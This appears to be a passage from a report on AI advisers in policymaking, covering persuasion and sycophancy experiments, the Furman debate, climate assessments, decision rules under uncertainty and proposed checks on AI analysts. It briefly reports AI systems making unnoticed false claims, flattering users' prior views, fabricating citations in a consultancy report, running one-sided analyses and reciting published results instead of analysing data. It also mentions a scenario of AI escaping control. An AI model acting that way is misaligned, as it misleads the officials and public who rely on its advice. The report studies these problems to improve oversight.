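People may also follow an adviser because it argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance, and four of them were world champions. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

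Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

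Most of the effect on opinions faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. This is only limited reassurance for governments, because a minister may sign a contract in the same week as receiving the advice. But Hackenburg and colleagues had told their AI systems to persuade people, and an AI policy adviser normally wouldn't be told to do that.

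*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested more ordinary advice. Before hearing from an AI, 1,500 participants said which way they leaned on decisions about investments, forecasts, public policy and other matters. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for that leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, and on questions with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the AI to push people further apart.

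### Replacing a president's economists

In October 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said he would rely on AI for most of the analysis he once got from staff. *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin, 2026) quotes him as saying that, given a choice between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". He considered them more factually reliable than any human if other AI agents checked their work.

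Furman later qualified the claim in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), saying that about ten people with AI could do most of what the council's 35 did in his day. He would keep people to attend meetings, brief the president, testify to Congress and argue with other economists.

*Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) collected replies. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that a president wants to know how a jobs report fits the administration's agenda, and that AI is bad at reading a room. Claudia Sahm, who had worked for Furman, pointed out that Furman's junior staff went on to run Treasury policy and research institutes. Casey Mulligan, who served on the council in President Trump's first term, had built AI tools at two federal offices and found that faster research increased demand for it, so the offices needed more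 economists.

Sahm made a more serious objection in a Bloomberg column, according to 凤凰网's *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. She argued that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas and that AI models tend not to point them out. Economists on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve have less to lose by saying no to a president. Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought the most valuable thing he had ever done was write a 1960s memo against using atomic bombs to widen the Panama Canal.

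The experiments partly support Sahm. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI favoured arguments that people already liked, and some AI analysts leaned towards a belief that researchers had assigned them. But Conlon and Schwardmann's AI still drew people away from their initial views. Bernstein's argument is an odd case for human advisers, because fitting analysis to a president's agenda can easily become adjusting it to produce a desired outcome. Furman may be right about factual reliability, but a climate model's recommendation can depend on a discount rate that nobody discussed, even when every fact in the model is correct.

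### What governments have got from AI so far

British officials have tried AI earlier in policymaking, when they are still looking for options. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) describes pilots of Policy Atlas, a tool built by the British innovation charity Nesta that finds and summarises evidence on policies around the world. Forty people at the Department of Health and Social Care and ten at the Cabinet Office have used it on live questions.

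Users said the tool saved time, especially when finding out what other countries had tried, though one reported that understanding and weighing the evidence took as long as before. This account comes from the developers, who did not compare the resulting advice with advice prepared without the tool. Finding out what other countries have tried is still a sensible first use for such a tool, since officials tend to consider a narrow range of familiar policies. But a tool could also narrow the range if officials never looked beyond the policies it listed.

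In 2025 Australia's employment department published the consulting firm Deloitte's review of a system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte, which had used a language model for part of the work, issued a corrected version and refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000. The department said the recommendations had not changed. A poor assumption in a thirty-year projection would be much harder to spot than an invented reference, which anyone can look up.

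AI advice doesn't have to be perfect to improve on what some governments do now. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, recalls seeing four men from the same school settle a policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, to be announced the next morning. She also describes a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales, launched in 2014 without a pilot. The government paid private companies based partly on whether offenders reoffended, although the data took two years to arrive and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company.

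The justice ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of new offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. An AI system might have identified the flaw in the payment scheme, but its warning would have helped only if ministers had taken it more seriously than they took probation staff's objections to the reform.

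### AI in climate assessments

The IPCC has a stronger practical reason to use AI, because its authors can no longer read all the research on climate change. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, reports that the studies cited in the IPCC's first assessment amounted to about 60 per cent of the indexed research on climate change, compared with around 15 per cent for the sixth. One of the sixth assessment's main reports ran to more than 3,000 pages.

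Al Khourdajie recommends AI for searching, sorting and mapping research, with experts in charge. He argues that the tools available in 2025 could not judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting findings, which is the main work of an assessment. He proposes that the IPCC either build its own tools or assess AI-produced analyses that others have published. In both cases, people would check how the software selected its evidence.

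Ou, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious role for AI in *Artificial intelligence to support cross-disciplinary climate change research*. They argue that large general-purpose AI models could combine research on climate risks with research on how societies respond, and support decisions about both. Al Khourdajie also co-wrote this paper, so the two positions don't come from opposing groups.

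Getting people to accept the result is the harder problem. In *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2026) consider four possibilities: rapid adoption of AI agents, a belief that AI is more reliable than experts, caution among researchers, and a public backlash. They point out that the IPCC exists partly to give governments a shared account of the facts. A faster assessment would not be worth it if governments stopped accepting it as common ground. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that people in Britain generally trusted AI less than experts but more than newspapers, and on climate change more than friends and family.

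### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, technology executives argued publicly about whether people should hand some decisions entirely to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills quoted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

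Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) in Newsweek. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making different products, according to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI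 and free will* (Mills, 2026). Axios stood by its original report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

All three executives therefore say that people should govern, but governing is hard to separate from completing a task when the advice is long-range. Estimating the cost of a sea wall is a task, while deciding how much the safety of people in 2120 is worth today is part of governing. A model such as DICE combines both kinds of judgement in one calculation, so an official who accepts the result may hand over the decision about what future safety is worth without realising it.

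### When it makes sense to follow an adviser

Following a better-informed adviser is often rational. Suppose an adviser answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and a client 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 44 per cent of questions, and the adviser will be right in about 73 per cent of those disagreements. A client who always overrules the adviser will get 20 more answers wrong in every hundred than one who always follows the advice.

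However, the client has to know that the adviser is that good. Even an adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time has about a one-in-twenty chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 questions right. If each answer can be checked within a day, the client can collect hundreds of results and find out how accurate the adviser is. If a policy takes thirty years to work, the client has to wait that long for the first result, and by then the developer will have replaced the AI system many times.

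Supporters of deference can reply that ministers have no thirty-year record either, and that an AI system has read far more than any of them. This is a good reason to consult the system, and perhaps to trust it over a minister on factual questions, but reading more doesn't give anyone the right to decide how to divide costs between generations. Voters can also remove a minister whose values they reject.

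Success on short-term questions is some evidence that a system's long-range advice is reliable. A system that predicts next year's energy prices well deserves more trust on that question, and long-range advice often starts from such figures. But a good short-term record can leave the most important assumptions in long-range advice untested. For example, World3 matched three decades of growth, but those decades did not test the part of the model that produces the collapse.

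The experiments on deference have a similar limit, since most measured choices that took seconds or minutes. Long-range policies usually pass through several departments over months, which gives more people a chance to find a mistake, though each may assume that someone else has checked. The exact rates of deference among students and online workers are therefore poor estimates of how often treasury officials would defer. Jones and colleagues' finding about feedback is more likely to apply to officials, because extra time doesn't help them judge an adviser's record before any results have arrived.

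## Methods for using contested models without deferring to them

An official who can't check a thirty-year projection can still ask whether a decision would be sound if the projection were wrong. Economists, policy analysts and modellers have developed several ways to do this. Most predate AI advisers, and the evidence that they improve decisions is uneven.

### Incredible certitude

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, uses the term "incredible certitude" for firm predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. One form is conventional certitude, a prediction that people generally accept but that may be false. One of his standard examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills will cost. In March 2010 it projected that President Obama's health reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although nobody could predict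 so precisely how employers and patients would respond. Another form is dueling certitudes, in which rival experts start from different assumptions and make contradictory predictions with equal confidence.

Manski finds both in two American climate reports from 2025. The Department of Energy published the first in July. Its five authors, all known as contrarians, accepted that the world is warming but argued that the economic damage might be smaller than commonly believed. In September, sixteen researchers writing for the National Academies concluded that the 2009 Endangerment Finding was right and that the evidence for it had become stronger. They cited no contrarian research and barely mentioned the Department of Energy report.

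Manski's main complaint is that neither report weighs costs against benefits. The Academies' report describes the harm from warming in words and leaves out the cost of cutting emissions. The Energy Department's report emphasises that cost and plays down the harm. It does quantify some of the uncertainty, noting that climate models give between 1.8 and 5.7°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, and it argues that strict controls become more urgent above 4.5°C while none are worth their cost below 2°C. But it then argues against regulating American vehicle emissions because the effect on the global climate would be too small to detect. Almost every country could use the same argument to excuse itself, and Manski points out that mainstream researchers draw the opposite conclusion from it, that countries need to act together.

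The complaint is fair, because someone who read both reports still wouldn't know how much to spend on cutting emissions. It is less fair to treat the two reports as equally at fault. The Academies' committee had to answer a yes-or-no question because the legal finding was yes or no, and the cost of cutting emissions has no bearing on whether emissions cause harm. Manski also counts the American Meteorological Society's statement that experts "overwhelmingly agree" as conventional certitude. Expert agreement can be mistaken, but agreement on the causes of warming rests on many separate kinds of measurement, while estimates of the damage in money have much weaker support.

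### Minimax regret

Manski wants analysts to stop averaging rival models and use minimax regret, the least-regret rule from the example about DeepMind's ranking. A policy's regret under each model is how much worse it does than the best policy under that model. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, which considers only each policy's worst outcome.

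Suppose three climate models are in dispute. The table gives the total cost, in trillions of dollars, of two policies under each model, counting both emission cuts and climate damage.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of moderate policy | 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Cost of aggressive policy | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Regret of moderate policy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Regret of aggressive policy | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

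Minimax regret picks the aggressive policy. An analyst who gives models A, B and C probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent would pick the moderate policy, because its expected cost is 2.4 and the aggressive policy's is 3.25. The two methods disagree because of model C. If A stays twice as likely as B, the aggressive policy has the lower expected cost once the probability of C passes about 23 per cent. Someone who follows minimax regret here is acting as though C were at least that likely, without having to defend the figure.

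In this example maximin also picks the aggressive policy, but in other cases it can choose very badly. Suppose a fourth model predicts disaster whatever anyone does, with a cost of 20 for the moderate policy and 20.1 for the aggressive one. Maximin switches to the moderate policy because of a difference of 0.1. The regrets in the disaster are tiny, so they don't change the choice under minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a reason why planners like minimax regret. Another reason is that public bodies can follow a clear procedure without inventing probabilities.

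In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022) applied the minimax-regret rule to six climate models and seven discount rates from 1 to 7 per cent. They compared 43 policies, one for each of the 42 combinations of model and rate, plus one of doing nothing. The rule pointed to a discount rate of 2 per cent, and in most versions the chosen policy kept warming below 2°C.

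The arithmetic of discounting probably explains part of this result. The study measures regret in present value, and a loss a century away counts about 320 times as much at a discount rate of 1 per cent as at 7 per cent, so the largest regrets over climate damage come from the low rates. The study also treats the discount rate like the choice of climate model, but the discount rate is partly a value judgement, and later evidence cannot settle that part.

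### Why critics reject the rule

The answer depends on which models are on the list. Without model C, the moderate policy has no regret, so the rule selects it. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner chooses a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to build, at most two scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner includes. In their view, the rule often replaces arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Britain's electricity system operator has used the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to recommend how much capacity the government should secure.

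The list of options matters too, as with the wage subsidy in the DeepMind example. Anderson and Zachary warn that a company competing for a contract could exploit this, for instance by submitting a proposal it does not expect to win.

An added option can change the choice between the others only if it would be the best one under at least one model, a property that *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) builds into its version of the rule. Planners can therefore partly protect themselves by removing options that nobody could carry out. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, reject the assumption behind the criticism. They want a rule that leads to good results in the decision at hand, and they don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. That position is reasonable for a single planner who lists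 the options honestly, but it doesn't help when interested parties write the list.

The rule can also favour the option with the less certain outcome, so it is not cautious in the everyday sense. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) applies it to young offenders in Utah, where judges had confined 11 per cent. Of those confined, 23 per cent committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. If analysts assume nothing about how each group would have fared under the other sentence, confining nobody would keep between 36.5 and 47.5 per cent from reoffending, and confining everybody between 2.5 and 91.5 per cent. The largest regret is 55 percentage points for confining nobody and 45 for confining everybody, so the rule recommends confinement, even though its effect is less certain. The calculation also leaves out the harm of locking people up.

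Dominitz and Manski concede that there is no justification for thinking any of the six climate models is correct. They propose giving each model a grade between 0 and 1, multiplying the regret under that model by its grade, and adding an entry for "none of these". In the example, if A has a grade of 1 and C a grade below 0.4, the method selects the moderate policy. Grading models is more realistic than either including or excluding them, but somebody again has to choose numbers that can determine which policy is selected.

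The extra entry is still a useful reminder that some relevant theories may not have been developed yet. When two economists modelled what the Federal Reserve believed from 1960 onwards, they had to give each of two theories a 1 per cent probability for 1959, when nobody had yet developed either.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation described a method that starts from a policy instead of a forecast. Their book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) set out what analysts now call robust decision making:

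1. Take a policy that somebody has proposed.
2. Run it through a model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which the policy fails.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions, often by adding a warning sign to watch for and a planned response, then run it again.

One demonstration of the method used Wonderland, a small world model of population, the economy and the environment. Every policy fixed in advance failed badly in some futures. A policy that set an early limit on emissions, and relaxed it if the cost rose too high, did better across the range of futures.

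In 2010, Lempert and David Groves reported on RAND's work with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. The agency's existing plan led to high costs when rainfall declined sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. Letting the agency add measures as shortages approached cut the number of high-cost cases by 72 per cent. Starting groundwater storage and water recycling sooner, while continuing to monitor supplies, cut it by more than 80 per cent.

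Managers could use these findings without agreeing on how likely a drier climate was. However, the percentages are shares of simulated futures, and the analysts chose the range of futures. If they had included more dry ones, the existing plan would have looked worse. The study also can't show how much money the agency saved, because nobody can observe the shortages that a different plan would have caused.

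The method can also show which uncertainties deserve more research. *Computational Intelligence for Studying Sustainability Challenges* tested nine climate policy regimes in 600 cases that varied four assumptions, including the discount rate. The best policy depended most on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how easily clean energy can replace fossil fuels. The method requires a fast model and enough staff time to interpret thousands of results.

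### Britain's five AI futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies a similar idea without a computer model. The office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how widely people would use it, and defined two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for five. The 2026 set uses six uncertainties because it separates job losses from the spread of AI.

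The five new scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and disruption is limited, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task and escapes human control. The office gives no likelihoods and leaves out British government action, so that departments can test their own policies against each future.

Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, job losses mostly affect junior and routine roles, and the plan might be enough. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large share of cognitive workers and most of the profits go overseas. Retraining would then have too many applicants, too few jobs to train them for and less tax revenue to pay for it. The department could keep the plan and also prepare income support that starts if unemployment among office workers passes a set level.

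Even here, the office makes forecasts. Its key findings describe the market for the most advanced AI as "expected to remain highly concentrated", yet in "Open Frontier" many companies and nations compete at the frontier. A reader could reasonably conclude that the office thinks this scenario unlikely, although it declined to give likelihoods. Without likelihoods, a minister can't use the scenarios to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off. The earlier set needed replacing within three years. The office reports that departments have used it widely to stress-test policies, which shows demand for scenarios but doesn't establish that they improve decisions.

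### Audits, comparisons and open code

Sensitivity analysis tests a model's numbers. Sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, also examines why the model was built, who gains from its results, what it leaves out, and whether its builders have understated the uncertainty. In an earlier study of this kind, Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres examined the sensitivity analysis that Stern had added to defend the estimates in his climate review. They concluded that the analysis didn't support the estimates, because the results varied too much with the assumptions.

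Saltelli and 21 co-authors gave similar advice to a wider public in a manifesto that *Nature* published in June 2020, when governments were relying on models of the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. One of their more useful warnings is that a more detailed model may be less certain, because each added parameter introduces error.

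An audit costs little compared with building a model, but it requires outsiders with time and expertise. Two auditors may also disagree, because there is no set standard for passing. The European Commission's guidance on assessing new laws recommends sensitivity auditing, but there is little evidence that the audits or the manifesto have changed many decisions.

Model comparison has a better record of finding faults. Modelling teams run the same scenario and compare the results, as energy modellers have done at Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum since 1976. Cai reports that Folini and colleagues checked the climate part of the 2016 DICE model against an international comparison of large climate models and found that Nordhaus had calibrated it badly. In a later round of the same comparison, several models warmed faster than other evidence supported. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore combined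 the models with that evidence instead of simply averaging them, which changed the official projections. Each round takes dozens of teams several years.

Agreement between models can mislead if they share assumptions. Suppose ten models each have a typical error of 1°C, made up of a shared error of 0.6°C and a separate one of 0.8°C. (Independent errors combine as squares, and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.) Averaging the models reduces the separate errors to about 0.25°C but leaves the shared one unchanged, so the average is still typically wrong by 0.65°C. The spread between the models reflects only the separate errors. Giving more weight to models that match past data better may not help, because DeCanio and colleagues point out that such a match has not proved a reliable sign of skill at prediction.

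Open code let outsiders find the division by zero in FUND. Access to a spreadsheet similarly let them find problems in a 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which reported that economies shrank by 0.1 per cent a year on average when public debt exceeded 90 per cent of output. Politicians cited the paper to support spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues showed that a formula in the spreadsheet had left out five countries, and they recalculated average growth as 2.2 per cent. The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Most of the difference came from choices about which years to include and how to weight countries, which nobody could have examined properly without the spreadsheet.

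Published code can still be hard to read. The US Energy Information Administration has released its national energy model, but in *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration*, DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), who work for the agency, describe it as difficult to understand and use. After thirty years of additions, the model is written in a mixture of programming languages, and staff can test its uncertainty only by setting up one scenario after another. The agency began work on a replacement in 2022.

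### Checks on AI advice

Governments could apply the same ideas to AI systems that analyse data or run models for them. Researchers have tried some of these checks on AI analysts, but only in short analyses of existing data, not in advice about the distant future.

| Check | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|
| Publish every analysis tried | Partly: full logs exposed one-sided searches, but whether publishing them improves decisions is untested |
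| Vary the assigned viewpoint | Yes |
| Fix the plan before seeing results | Only indirectly |
| State the values used | No, a proposal |
| Have separate teams rebuild the result | Partly, on published studies |

Bertran and colleagues want anyone who publishes an AI analysis to include the exact prompts and a specification curve, a chart that sorts all the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether the reported figure is typical or extreme, but the chart can't reveal a bias in the whole search. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposite beliefs gradually moved towards different kinds of analysis, so each agent's chart could have looked reassuring.

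Giving two groups of agents opposing viewpoints deals with this problem. If both groups reach similar results, the conclusion doesn't depend much on what the analyst hoped to find. If they differ, the advice should include the size of the gap. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 20 agents on each side would cost about $67. Long-range models would cost more to run, but still little compared with most national policies. Bertran and colleagues warn that AI analysts may share blind spots, so agreement between viewpoints is weaker evidence when every agent runs on the same model.

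A plan fixed in advance would specify the damage functions, discount rates and tests that the AI system will use, and the result that would count against the policy. The main argument for such a plan is that agents that searched freely without one found "significant" effects in data that contained none. But a rigid plan can do harm. An analyst who had promised to use all 1,600 regions in the Potsdam study would have had to keep the faulty figures for Uzbekistan. It would be better to allow changes and require the system to record each one, with the reason and the result before and after.

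Stating values is probably the easiest check. For every recommendation, the adviser could state the discount rate, the goal and the people whose losses it counts, then show what happens under an alternative choice for each. With the simulator that Mi and colleagues built, this would have shown how much the recommended taxes depended on the goal. The adviser still chooses which alternatives to show, so the client should choose some of them.

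One trial of rebuilding gave encouraging results. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices that the team hadn't written down made no difference to the conclusion. But in pilot runs, some agents repeated the study's published findings from memory instead of analysing the data, so they checked nothing. Rebuilding an unpublished policy model would avoid this problem. The teams should also use AI systems from different companies. If two reviewers each miss a fifth of the errors, both will miss 4 per cent of them if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 per cent if they miss the same ones.

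None of these checks will find a possibility that everyone left out. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that intelligence matters most to a decision in drawing up a realistic list of what might be true. A planner will dismiss good options if the list is too short and can hardly rule anything out if it is too long. An AI system trained on a wide range of texts might help by suggesting missing models and assumptions. Researchers could test this by removing an important feedback from an unfamiliar model and counting how often the system identifies the omission.
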